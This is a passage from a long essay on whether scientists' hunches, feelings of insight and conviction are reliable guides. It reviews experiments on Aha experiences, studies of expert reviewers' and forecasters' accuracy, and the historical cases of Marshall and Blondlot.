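These results support the idea that ease and pleasure cause judgements of coherence. They also show people mistaking sharp print for evidence that three words share a link. In Schwarz's terms, the feeling was incidental, like a good mood from sunshine. A biologist reading a clearly written proposal might feel the same ease and conclude that the idea is coherent.

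Mood also seems to affect accuracy. In several experiments, people told linked from unlinked triads better in a good mood and worse in a bad one. Remmers and Michalak (2016), in *Losing Your Gut Feelings*, describe one study in which a bad mood reduced accuracy only for people who said they had trouble getting out of bad moods. But a good mood also helps people reach remote associations, which would make links easier to find even if pleasure was never a signal. The mood experiments therefore can't distinguish the fluency-affect account from spreading activation alone.

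Remmers and colleagues tested the account themselves in 2020 with 70 people, half of whom had depression. Printing the triads in high or low contrast made no difference in either group. Both groups were more likely to see a link when the words were pleasant than when they were unpleasant, especially when a link existed. The experiment had no neutral words, so this difference may have arisen because unpleasant words made people less likely to see a link. The researchers also didn't measure what participants felt. The results support a role for pleasantness more than a role for ease, which is a problem for a theory in which ease produces the pleasure.

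### Hunches in people with depression

Depression often dulls pleasure. If hunches about word links depend on small pleasures, people with depression should have less accurate ones, and at first this seemed true. In the first study that Remmers and Michalak review, 29 inpatients were worse than 27 healthy people at telling linked word triads from unlinked ones. Patients who had trouble concentrating and making decisions did worse than the other patients.

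In a follow-up with 39 patients at a day clinic, those with more severe depression again did worse on the triads, but they did better at judging whether a blurred picture showed a real object. A further group of 27 inpatients outperformed 30 healthy people on the pictures. Scores on the two tasks were almost uncorrelated, although psychologists had used both to measure "intuition". There may be no general talent for hunches, in which case someone's good hunches about experiments would be weak evidence that their hunches about problems are good too.

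Remmers and colleagues registered their predictions before running the 2020 replication, which did not confirm the original deficit. The 35 inpatients judged 50 per cent of linked triads and 32 per cent of unlinked triads to be linked, while the 35 healthy people did so for 47 and 28 per cent. The gap between the rates for linked and unlinked triads averaged 18 percentage points for the patients and 19 for the healthy group.

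This weakens the case that blunted affect makes hunches less accurate, but it doesn't rule out a fairly large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from patients being 9 points worse than healthy people to 8 points better, and a loss of 9 points would be nearly half of the healthy group's advantage over chance. The patients also missed more trials across the whole session, and Remmers and colleagues left missed trials out of the scores, which may have excluded some of the harder triads from the patients' results. Most importantly, the patients responded to pleasant words about as much as healthy people did, so depression may not have removed the brief pleasure that the theory requires.

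### Right and wrong Ahas

An Aha experience is the feeling that a solution has suddenly arrived and is obviously correct. Unlike someone with a hunch about a triad, the person now has an answer. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue that the feeling is useful because it helps people pick the right solution without checking it. For that to work, people must have stronger Ahas about right answers than about wrong ones.

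Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of 37 magic tricks and asked how the magician had done each one. Whenever students had an idea, they rated their feeling of insight, or "Aha", from 0 to 100 and then typed in the solution. They got no feedback on whether they were right. The students produced 654 correct solutions and 1,124 incorrect ones, excluding two tricks that no one solved.

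Correct solutions received an average Aha rating of 66.5 and incorrect ones 52.3, so correct solutions tended to come with a stronger Aha. But 417 of the incorrect solutions, or 37 per cent, had ratings above the average for correct ones. If about half of the correct solutions, some 327, were also above that average, a solution with a strong Aha would have been right only about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for all solutions. There were so many wrong answers partly because Danek and Wiley had encouraged students to type in ideas they weren't sure of.

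Students also rated separate parts of the experience. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty each predicted the Aha rating, for both right and wrong solutions. The results for suddenness and certainty are unsurprising, because the instructions had described an Aha as sudden and confident. But the instructions hadn't mentioned pleasure, and it was the strongest predictor, which suggests that affect is part of an Aha. It is less clear whether affect adds any information beyond certainty, because students' ratings of certainty alone averaged 70.6 for correct solutions and 56.1 for incorrect ones, about the same difference as for the Aha ratings.

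How well an Aha predicts accuracy also depends on the type of puzzle. In Webb, Little and Cropper's *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016), the correlation between Aha strength and accuracy was .50 for classic insight puzzles, which mislead people at the start, and .41 for puzzles that ask for a word that forms a compound with each of three others. It was .02 for problems that people solve by working through steps, but Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, cite other studies that found a sizeable link on logic and analytic problems. Webb, Little and Cropper's correlations compare people's average scores. Like most of the skin response studies, they don't show that a person's strongest Ahas were their most accurate.

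Wiley and Miller doubt that an Aha marks any special kind of thinking. They gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them. The strongest Ahas came from people whose first move was correct. This contradicts the traditional theory, which says that an Aha comes from rethinking a wrong start, as most people have to do on such puzzles. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an Aha from cues such as how easily the answer came and how pleased they are to have it. A researcher's feeling of insight might then partly reflect how easily the idea came to her.

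### False insights on demand

If people infer insight from how easily an answer comes, an experimenter should be able to create a false feeling of insight by making a wrong answer come easily. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) did so with anagrams in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*. Their 150 students studied lists of ten related words, such as FLOWERPOT, SHOVEL and SEEDLING, and then solved four anagrams per list. One of the four was designed to suggest a wrong answer. For example, the letters of ENDANGER were arranged to look as much as possible like GARDENER.

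The students reported an Aha about a wrong answer on 37 per cent of the trap anagrams, compared with 7 to 9 per cent of the other kinds. These false insights felt almost as strong as true ones, averaging 5.81 out of 10 compared with 6.12. The difference was statistically significant but too small for anyone to use it to tell a true insight from a false one.

The biologist could easily mislead herself in the same way. If she spends a fortnight reading about one enzyme and then looks at her odd measurement, an explanation involving that enzyme will come to mind quickly and feel right, partly because of what she has been reading. An Aha can even make an unrelated claim seem more likely to be true. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people judged statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals". They rated statements as more likely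 to be true if they had just unscrambled one of the words, especially if doing so gave them an Aha. This happened with both true and false statements.

A strong Aha may also make an error harder to give up. In Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues' *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (2024), 160 people tried to solve picture-like word puzzles in Russian, such as the word for "knowledge" with a space in the middle, meaning a gap in knowledge. They then saw the correct answer and marked their own. They marked 269 wrong answers as right, and their Aha ratings for these averaged 3.29 out of 7, compared with 2.44 for wrong answers they marked as wrong.

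Moroshkina and colleagues didn't manipulate the Aha experience, so it may not have caused the refusals. Some wrong answers were probably close to the right one, which would make them more satisfying and easier to defend. Still, the participants had the correct answer in front of them and nothing at stake. A scientist who has spent two years working on an insight has more reason to hold on to it.

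### Getting warmer

A researcher deciding whether to continue needs a feeling that is informative before the answer arrives, and an Aha comes too late. In 1986, Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate every ten seconds how "warm" they were, meaning how close they felt to a solution. On insight puzzles, warmth usually stayed low and then jumped when the answer came, so people didn't know they were about to succeed. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe found that on routine algebra problems, warmth rose gradually as people approached the answer.

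Danek and Wiley report that a jump in warmth, the feeling of being close to a solution, came before 76 per cent of correct solutions in Metcalfe's 1986 experiment, but also before 52 per cent of incorrect ones. Solutions without a jump were twice as common among the wrong answers (48 per cent) as among the right ones (24 per cent). On these puzzles, a steady sense of getting closer was, if anything, a sign that the answer was wrong. People may have been persuading themselves to accept an answer that almost fitted.

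Ratings are a better guide to correctness when people give them after reaching a solution. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016) had 51 people watch 32 magic tricks. Participants were more confident in solutions that came with a feeling of insight, and those solutions were more often correct. Someone who has an answer can compare it with the facts of the problem, even if she does so too quickly to notice, but she can't do this while she is still stuck.

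People have some early sense of which problems they can solve. Moroshkina and colleagues asked people to rate each puzzle's difficulty five seconds after it appeared. Excluding puzzles solved almost at once, the ratings averaged about 4 out of 7 for puzzles people went on to solve, 5 for those they got wrong and 5.5 for those they never answered. This is compatible with Metcalfe's result, because difficulty ratings compare one puzzle with another, while warmth ratings track progress on a single puzzle. So a hunch about which of three projects is feasible may deserve some trust. A feeling partway through a project of being nearly there, or of getting nowhere, may deserve much less if the project needs a new idea, but it is more informative if the remaining work is routine.

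### How much a hunch should raise confidence

The value of a hunch depends on how common right answers are to begin with, as well as on the hit and false-alarm rates. In the 2020 depression study, healthy people sensed a link in 47 per cent of linked triads and 28 per cent of unlinked ones. If they saw 100 triads, 30 of them linked, they would sense a link in about 14 of those 30 and in about 20 of the other 70. About 14 of their 34 hunches would be right, so a hunch would raise the chance of a link from 30 to about 42 per cent. When they sensed no link, the chance would fall to 24 per cent.

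The general rule is easiest to state in odds, where a 30 per cent chance is odds of 3 to 7:

odds after the hunch = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the ratio is 0.47 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.7. Zander and colleagues' broader rates of 63.6 and 48.8 per cent give a ratio of only 1.3, and the same hunch would then raise a 30 per cent chance to 36 per cent.

If three in ten of the biologist's projects succeed, and her hunches about projects are as good as those people's hunches about triads, then her good feeling about the odd reading should raise her estimate of the project's chance of success from 30 to 42 per cent. That is a sensible reason to choose it over an otherwise equally promising project, but a poor reason to dismiss two bad results. Her own ratio might be much higher or lower than 1.7. To find out, she would have to write down her hunches before starting and learn what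 became of all her projects, including those that gave her no good feeling.

### Puzzles with known answers and research without them

The experimenter knows the answers to all of these puzzles, and people spend seconds or minutes on them. Everyone also knows enough ordinary vocabulary to sense that SALT and FOAM might go together, but a biologist at the edge of her field may have no comparable knowledge for a hunch to draw on. Whether long experience makes up for this depends on how regular the field is and how quickly mistakes are corrected.

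McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed a diary study that comes closer to real work. Every evening for two weeks, 53 professional writers and 45 physicists described their most creative idea of the day, noted whether it had come with an Aha moment and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

| Ideas | Average rating that evening | Average rating six months later |
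|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an Aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without an Aha | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an Aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without an Aha | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers' Aha ideas began more than a point ahead of their other ideas and ended about a quarter of a point ahead, while the physicists' Aha ideas kept most of their lead. McGuinness and colleagues think the groups differed because physicists mostly work on problems with one right answer, which their existing knowledge can help them recognise, whereas a story can succeed in many ways. They found a similar pattern in the laboratory. When people had to invent ideas freely, the strength of an Aha predicted their own opinion of an idea's creativity far better than it predicted an objective score.

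The physicists' results are encouraging for trusting scientific hunches, but the physicists rated their own ideas, and one may rate an idea more highly because she remembers that it thrilled her. The ratings also measure creativity, and a creative idea can be false. Research includes both problems with a right answer, such as explaining the biologist's odd reading, and decisions where several choices could turn out well, such as which of three projects she should spend a month on. In those decisions, her position is closer to that of the writers, whose Aha ideas lost most of their lead within six months.

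## What do scientists say about hunches, and how well do experts judge research?

People solving puzzles in a laboratory have known the task for a few minutes, whereas a scientist may have worked on a problem for decades. Many eminent scientists say that hunches have served them well, but few kept a record of the hunches that failed. Other researchers have therefore collected experts' judgements of research in advance and compared them with what happened later. Experts forecast some outcomes fairly well, especially when many of them pool their opinions. At other tasks, such as ranking good proposals against each other, they do little better than chance.

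### A survey of chemists' hunches

In 1931, the American chemists Washington Platt and R. A. Baker published the best-known survey of hunches in research. *What Is the Hunch?* (Hodson, 1935) reports that they sent questionnaires to 1,450 scientists and received 232 replies. A third of the respondents had hunches frequently, half had them occasionally and 17 per cent never did. Most said that a hunch gave them a central idea but not the details. More than half tried to bring hunches on, most often by dropping the problem for a while and working on something else.

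Only 7 per cent said that their hunches were always right, and the others said theirs were right 10 to 90 per cent of the time. Beveridge (1950), in *The Art of Scientific Investigation*, thinks even these figures are probably too high, because people remember their successes better than their failures. He also reports that several eminent scientists have said that most of their intuitions turn out to be wrong and are forgotten.

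Only 16 per cent of the chemists surveyed replied, so the result is uncertain. About 193 of those who replied had experienced hunches. The true figure for everyone surveyed would be 13 per cent if none of the 1,218 people who didn't reply had ever had one, and 97 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but chemists who had never had a hunch had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about hunches, so they may be underrepresented in the replies.

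Even with better recall and a full set of replies, Platt and Baker's figures couldn't show how good scientists' judgement is. If 60 per cent of a chemist's hunches are right, she may be an excellent judge, or she may work on problems where 60 per cent of everyone's ideas are right. In the word-triad experiments, psychologists could tell these cases apart because they also knew how often people sensed a link that wasn't there, but Platt and Baker had no comparable information. Their figures also cover only sudden solutions, not the biologist's vaguer sense of where to look.

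### Poincaré's sieve

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described a more specific role for feeling. A mathematician could combine known facts in more ways than she could examine in a lifetime, and almost all of the combinations would be useless. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, he suggests that the unconscious mind blindly produces many of them, but that only the harmonious ones stir the mathematician's sense of beauty, and this emotional response brings them to her attention. He compares the sense of beauty to a delicate sieve, and thinks nobody who lacks it can be a real creator.

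Poincaré argues that selecting for beauty also selects for usefulness. In his view, a harmonious arrangement lets the mind take in the whole without losing the details, which makes it easier to glimpse a general law, and he thinks only facts that lead to such laws are worth a mathematician's time. On this account, affect mainly directs the mathematician's attention to certain combinations, which she then thinks through.

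Poincaré's main example is his own work on what he called Fuchsian functions. As he stepped onto an omnibus during a geological excursion, it suddenly occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and verified the result when he got home. Less famously, he had begun this work by spending fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions could exist.

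He also admits that the feeling of certainty can be just as vivid when it is wrong, particularly when an idea comes to him while he is half asleep. He noticed that these false ideas would nearly always have been elegant if they had been true, which he takes as evidence for the sieve. This is modest evidence that elegance gets ideas noticed, but it also means that the sieve lets through false ideas that seem elegant, and that he needed a proof to catch them. He couldn't see what the sieve had kept out, so he would never have known if he had lost some useful ideas because they were ugly.

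Beveridge has a similar theory, that the emotion attached to an idea helps it reach consciousness. He wonders whether the scientists who report no intuitions are those who take no joy in new ideas. This is worth testing because it would compare people who have the feeling with people who lack it, although a difference between them might have another cause.

### Choosing problems for their beauty

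Poincaré mostly described how answers arrive. Hadamard (1945), in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*, extends the idea to choosing problems. Mathematicians can rarely foresee what a result will be useful for, so he argues that they have almost nothing to guide this choice except a feeling that a question deserves interest, which he identifies with the sense of beauty. He took this skill seriously enough that he judged research students who asked him for a topic to be second-rate, at least provisionally.

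He gives examples from mathematics. In 1893 he solved a problem in algebra with no use in mind, and seven years later the result was essential to a theory by the mathematician Ivar Fredholm. In 1913 Élie Cartan studied a class of geometric transformations that then had little appeal beyond the aesthetic. About fifteen years later, physicists needed them to explain the behaviour of electrons.

Hadamard picked these cases because they had turned out well, and he doesn't say how many beautiful problems led nowhere. He does mention some misses. He failed to discover Fredholm's theory, and he says he neglected a question in geometry because he had underestimated its beauty. The second explanation is a bit too convenient, because anyone can call a neglected problem beautiful once it turns out to matter. Hadamard even says that people are free to call the feeling of worth "beauty" or not, so his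 claim amounts to saying that mathematicians choose problems they feel are worth choosing. That is true, but it doesn't show that the feeling is a good guide.

Hadamard was stricter about other people's evidence. In the early twentieth century, a Swiss-led survey asked mathematicians some thirty questions about their working habits. He complains that it asked how they had succeeded but never why they had failed, and that hardly any of the respondents were important mathematicians. He thinks only first-rate ones would dare to discuss their failures.

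### Interviews with Nobel laureates

Irwin and Vickery (1996), in *Intuition wins Nobel prizes*, reported remarks by the educationist Guy Claxton at a British science meeting that year. Claxton said a study had found that Nobel laureates highly valued intuitive thought. He was probably referring to work by Ference Marton, Peter Fensham and Seth Chaiklin, who had analysed recorded discussions with laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine.

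*Research on intuition using intuition* (Dörfler and Eden, 2014) draws on 19 loosely structured interviews, which lasted more than an hour on average. Seventeen were with Nobel laureates and two with computer scientists who had won the leading prize in computer architecture. Dörfler and Eden had not set out to study intuition, but it came up so often that they made it a central theme. None of the 19 interviewees denied using it.

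The physicist Yoichiro Nambu described the sense that something clicks and seems interesting or promising as "a kind of feeling I have". Another physicist, James Cronin, said that over years of experience "you kind of have a sense of what's going to work". The economist Kenneth Arrow talked about steering students away from a topic when someone had already worked on it, or when "I can just see it doesn't work".

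Dörfler and Eden count all three as intuition, but they are rather different. Nambu's click sounds like affect. Cronin may be describing pattern recognition, which might work just as well without any feeling. Only the second half of Arrow's remark describes a hunch, because knowing that somebody else has already done the work is ordinary knowledge of the literature.

Their analysis of the interviews also made intuition easy to find. They defined it broadly, as "direct knowing", and counted laureates who avoided the word but described something similar. Dörfler did all the interviews, and Eden, who had not read the transcripts, then questioned him for many hours about his interpretation of them. They openly defend this as using intuition to study intuition. It may be a good way to notice themes, but it's a poor way to check whether those themes were already in the interviews.

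The larger problem is that they chose people because they had succeeded. Suppose 90 per cent of all scientists rely on hunches, and hunches make no difference to anyone's success. About 17 of every 19 prizewinners would then rely on hunches and sincerely credit them for their success. Learning whether hunches help would require the same interviews with equally experienced scientists whose work did not succeed. Arrow would also rarely have found out whether the topics he discouraged could have worked.

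### How much can reviewers foresee?

Funding agencies do keep records of what experts thought of a proposal before the work was done. Years later, one can compare the reviewers' scores with the number of papers and citations that came from it. Reviewers write down their reasons, so their scores aren't pure hunches, but each score still compresses a lot of judgement into one number. The comparison gives some idea of how much experienced scientists can foresee, whether by hunch or by reasoning.

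In their 2015 paper *Big Names or Big Ideas*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers had scored one standard deviation worse led to 7 per cent fewer publications and 15 per cent fewer citations. The differences remained when Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the reviewers were judging more than the applicants' reputations.

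That is real but limited foresight. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants in this set that reviewers had ranked in the top fifth of applications. Within that group, scores hardly distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. This matters because the NIH has money for only about one application in five, so many of its closest decisions are between proposals that all look good.

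Both analyses leave out the proposals that the NIH turned down, so reviewers may be better at spotting weak proposals than these figures suggest. Researchers can check this at journals, because authors can publish rejected papers elsewhere. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Among the rejected papers, those with worse reviewer scores received fewer citations on average. The prestige of the three journals can't explain this difference, because none of these papers appeared in them. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited of the 808 papers that were eventually published. If citations are a fair measure of importance, the experts missed the most important papers even though their judgements were right on average. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 papers without sending them to reviewers.

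Citations are a dubious measure of success, because a paper can attract them by being fashionable or by being wrong in an interesting way. But reviewers also disagree with each other, and showing this doesn't require a measure of success. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications in conditions modelled on the real process, and found essentially no agreement between reviewers who scored the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so once again the reviewers were comparing good proposals. They would probably have agreed more if the proposals had varied more in quality.

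Disagreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose that reviewers are interchangeable and that any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of r. The average score of k reviewers then can't correlate with any outcome more strongly than

√[k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)]

If r is 0.1, the ceiling for a single reviewer is about 0.32. For the average of ten reviewers it is about 0.73, because their quirks partly cancel out. Real accuracy may be far below these ceilings, since averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the reviewers share. Still, the ceilings suggest that one expert's feeling about a proposal might be nearly worthless even where the average feeling of a large group is informative.

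### Forecasting whether a result will hold up

Groups are quite good at one kind of research forecast, predicting whether a published finding will replicate (appear again when someone repeats the experiment). The biologist faced a similar question, since one of her three projects was to repeat a colleague's surprising result.

In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals Nature and Science, using much larger samples. Thirteen replicated. Beforehand, about 200 researchers had estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded bets on the outcomes. The final market prices correlated with the results at 0.84, and the average survey answers at 0.76.

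Those high figures probably overstate the forecasters' skill. When Michael Gordon and colleagues later combined this project with three similar ones, for a total of 103 findings, the markets picked the right outcome 73 per cent of the time and the correlation fell to 0.58. About half of the findings replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time.

The forecasters' skill may also owe less to expertise than it seems. Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers gave short plain-language descriptions of 27 studies to 233 people with no training in the field, who predicted whether the findings would replicate with 59 per cent accuracy. When the researchers also told people how strong the original evidence was, accuracy rose to 67 per cent. Adam Altmejd and colleagues trained a statistical model on features of the original studies, such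 as sample size and effect size, and its predictions were correct about 70 per cent of the time. These projects used different sets of studies, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that forecasting replications requires feelings, whether or not those come from scientific training.

Cancer researchers did much worse with experiments in their own field. In a 2017 study, Daniel Benjamin, David Mandel and Jonathan Kimmelman asked them to forecast the results of attempts to repeat laboratory experiments in cancer biology. On average, they gave each experiment a 75 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant effect again, but none of the five with results by then had done so. Researchers whose own work was more highly cited made better forecasts, but those with more expertise in the specific topic made worse ones. With only five experiments,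 bad luck could account for much of the error. But specialists may well be more attached to findings in their own speciality, and if so, that attachment would be making their judgement worse.

### Rating ideas before and after someone tries them

Choosing a new project means judging an idea that nobody has tried, whereas a replication forecast concerns a finding that already exists. Experts' ratings of untried ideas are normally impossible to check, because people carry out only the ideas they like. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang avoided this problem by assigning ideas to researchers at random.

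The ideas came from an earlier experiment by the same three researchers. Experts in language processing rated short proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing whether a human expert or a language model had written each one. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.64 on average compared with 4.84 for the humans' ideas, but they didn't agree much about individual proposals. Si and colleagues tested how well one set of reviewers could pick out the ideas that another set had ranked highly, and found 56 per cent agreement, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

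In the follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a short paper about the result. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas dropped significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

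The judges' first impressions in this contest were biased as well as noisy. The judges systematically overrated one kind of idea, apparently because it sounded fresh on paper, and the problems emerged only when somebody had to choose data and comparisons and make the idea work. They also rated "excitement", which makes this unusually direct evidence about an affect-like signal. It shows that excitement about an untested idea is an unreliable guide to excitement about the finished work.

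That conclusion has limits. The final scores are also experts' opinions, though better-informed ones. A good idea can fail because the person who carried it out was unlucky or unskilled, and with 43 projects, random assignment only roughly evens this out. The raters were also judging strangers' proposals in an afternoon. A researcher who has thought about her own idea for months may have a better sense of its prospects, or may only be more attached to it.

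### When intuition deserves trust

These mixed results have a fairly good explanation. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. They set out to find where they disagreed, but report in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that they mostly agreed. They conclude that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

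A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker has stable odds, so players can develop good intuitions, though they may still lose on a given night. The prices of individual shares and long-range political events offer so few usable cues that decades of experience don't help much. People in such fields still develop strong hunches and feel confident in them, so Kahneman and Klein warn against treating confidence as a sign that an intuition is right.

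Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease. A senior scientist can be in a similar position. If a good feeling about a project leads her to give it her best student and most of her budget, it will probably do better than the others, and she'll conclude that her feeling was right.

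Dörfler and Eden cite Kahneman and Klein, among others, for the view that the intuition of people with great expertise is worth trusting. But Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition concern the task as much as the person, and a Nobel prize shows only that someone did extremely well at something. Kahneman and Klein also point out that a professional can have skilled intuitions about some parts of a job and worthless ones about others, without being able to sense which are which.

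Mathematics meets both conditions when the question is whether an approach will lead to a proof. The subject is completely regular, and a working mathematician tries many steps a week and can usually tell when one has failed. That fits Poincaré's report that his sudden certainties were usually right. But nobody could get much practice within a single career at judging whether a problem is worth solving, because the answer can take years to become clear. Hadamard waited seven years for a use for his algebra, and it took about fifteen years to find one for Cartan's transformations.

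Laboratory experiments give quick feedback, but it's often ambiguous, and a negative result doesn't show what would have worked instead. Beveridge spent several years looking for the microbe that causes foot-rot in sheep. Each time he failed, he started again in the same way, by trying to identify the organism under a microscope and then grow it. The method seemed sensible to him throughout, and although he got plenty of feedback on each attempt, he got almost none on his choice of approach. When he had finally run out of possibilities, he tried growing mixtures of microbes until he found one that produced the disease, and that soon led him to the answer.

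Slow conceptual fields meet both conditions least well. If no experiment can show that a philosopher's argument about, say, the nature of explanation is mistaken, the quickest feedback she gets is what her colleagues think of it. She can learn from that, but she may be learning to sense which arguments her colleagues will like, and this could feel to her just like sensing which arguments are sound.

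Beveridge compares scientific taste to a writer's feel for language. A writer usually senses that a sentence is right and only occasionally needs to analyse its grammar. The comparison breaks down because scientists judging research get less practice and slower feedback than a writer, who has read and written many thousands of sentences and can check any of them in a few seconds. Beveridge says that only results can show how reliable someone's taste is, and that taste shouldn't replace reasoning where there is enough evidence to reason from.

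### Training taste

Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has mentored many newcomers, describes taste in a way that fits these conditions well. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network, which predicts poorly at first and improves as it trains on many examples, and he rejects the idea that taste is mystical or mostly inborn. Each research decision becomes a training example once the researcher learns how it turned out. Experiments supply these examples much faster than whole projects do, so he expects taste in choosing projects to develop more slowly.

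Suppose a researcher makes one checkable prediction about an experiment every week and chooses two new problems a year. After five years she has made about 250 predictions and chosen ten problems. If she is right about half the time, the standard error of her measured success rate, √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), is about 3 percentage points for experiments (n = 250) and 16 for problems (n = 10). She could then tell from her records whether her hunches about experiments were any good, but she could hardly distinguish talent from luck in her choice of problems.

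Nanda thinks taste includes gut feeling, but also explicit knowledge of the subject and an understanding of what the field needs. He thinks this knowledge and understanding can sharpen a person's intuitions or overrule them. Feelings also play a part in his own work. He gets excited by unexpected structure in his results and flinches from messy ones. When he has a beautiful hypothesis that he wants to believe, he may have an uncomfortable sense that it is unstable. He then tries to find the source of the discomfort, asks what the data would look like if that weakness were real, and designs an experiment to check.

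This role for a feeling is more modest and safer than the one Hadamard gave it. Nanda uses his unease to decide where to look, then runs an experiment to check whether there is anything there. If the feeling is wrong, he has wasted one experiment, whereas choosing a whole research programme on a wrong feeling can waste years. Nanda warns that people usually acquire conviction well before they acquire accurate intuitions.

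Since experience accumulates slowly, he recommends learning more from each decision. A researcher can write down what she expects from an experiment and why, then see what she missed. She can also predict her mentor's advice before asking for it, which lets her check her prediction in minutes instead of months. He also suggests guessing a paper's results before reading them, although he notes that published papers are a biased sample.

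The written predictions are probably the most valuable part of this advice, because they preserve the failed hunches that are missing from Platt and Baker's survey and from the laureates' recollections. The mentor's answers are quick and plentiful, but they are still only judgements. A student who practises on them will get better at predicting her mentor, but whether she also gets better at choosing research depends on the quality of the mentor's taste. The mentor may have learned which problems to choose from only a few dozen slow and noisy results.

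## When does conviction help a researcher persist, and when does it mislead?

Nanda warns that conviction usually comes before accurate intuition, but researchers need some conviction, because one who gave up at every setback would finish very little. Some famous discoveries, and some famous mistakes, came from people who carried on when nearly everyone thought they were wrong. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall was sure that bacteria cause ulcers. He was right, and later won a Nobel prize. Eighty years earlier, the French physicist René Blondlot was sure that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, but they don't exist. Nobody measured how convinced either man was, but both held on for years against serious opposition, so the strength of their conviction probably doesn't explain why only Marshall was right.

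### Marshall's bacteria

Barry Marshall was training as a physician in Perth in 1981 when he met the pathologist Robin Warren, who had seen bacteria in the stomachs of 20 patients. Doctors generally thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. For about eight months, Marshall and Warren couldn't grow the bacteria in the laboratory. At Easter 1982, a busy technician left a culture in the incubator for five days instead of throwing it out after two, and colonies appeared. Marshall tells this story in the Australian Academy of Science's 2008 interview *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*.

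They tested 100 patients and found the bacteria in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers, which form just below the stomach. According to the Lasker Foundation, their initial studies convinced them that the bacteria caused ulcers, which almost no one else believed. Sceptics had a reasonable alternative explanation, that the ulcers came first and made it easier for the bacteria to infect people.

To find out which came first, Marshall needed to infect a healthy stomach. He tried rats and pigs without success. In NewsBytes' *The Nobel-winning scientist who made himself sick*, he recalls having few friends and getting nowhere for six months. His boss took samples of Marshall's stomach lining, which contained no bacteria, and in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He began vomiting about five days later, and new samples taken on the tenth day were full of bacteria and white blood cells.

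Marshall had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but no ulcer. His experiment showed that the bacteria could make a healthy stomach ill, but not that they caused ulcers. Better evidence for that claim came from trials of antibiotics, especially an Austrian one in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drugs. In February 1994, an NIH panel concluded that ulcer patients with the bacteria should receive antimicrobial drugs, according to The Biomedical Scientist.

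### Blondlot's rays

Blondlot was already famous when he announced N-rays in 1903. He detected them by eye, from a slight brightening they were supposed to cause in a faint spark or a phosphorescent screen. According to Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, at least 30 papers confirming the rays came out in less than a year, although laboratories with more sophisticated methods couldn't find them.

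The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to Nature, which Hines reprints. Wood put his hand in the path of the rays and saw no change in the spark. His hosts said his eyes weren't sensitive enough, so he asked them to watch the screen and tell him when his hand was in the way. They never got it right, and they reported the screen brightening and darkening while he held his hand still.

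In another experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, as a glass prism does with light. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the American Physical Society's *September 1904* recounts that Blondlot kept seeing the same pattern. Wood also asked Blondlot and his assistant to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong three times out of three and blamed fatigue. Those three errors prove little, since someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight. The unchanged spectrum is much harder to reconcile with real rays, which would have needed the prism to spread them out.

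Wood suggested a better test using two sealed screens that looked identical. One would contain wet paper, which supposedly blocked the rays, and the other dry paper. An assistant would put one of the screens in the path of the rays, and someone who didn't know which it was would photograph the spark. Wood thought a day of this would settle the matter. According to Hines, Blondlot was still looking for N-rays after he retired in 1909.

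### What each man did with his excuses

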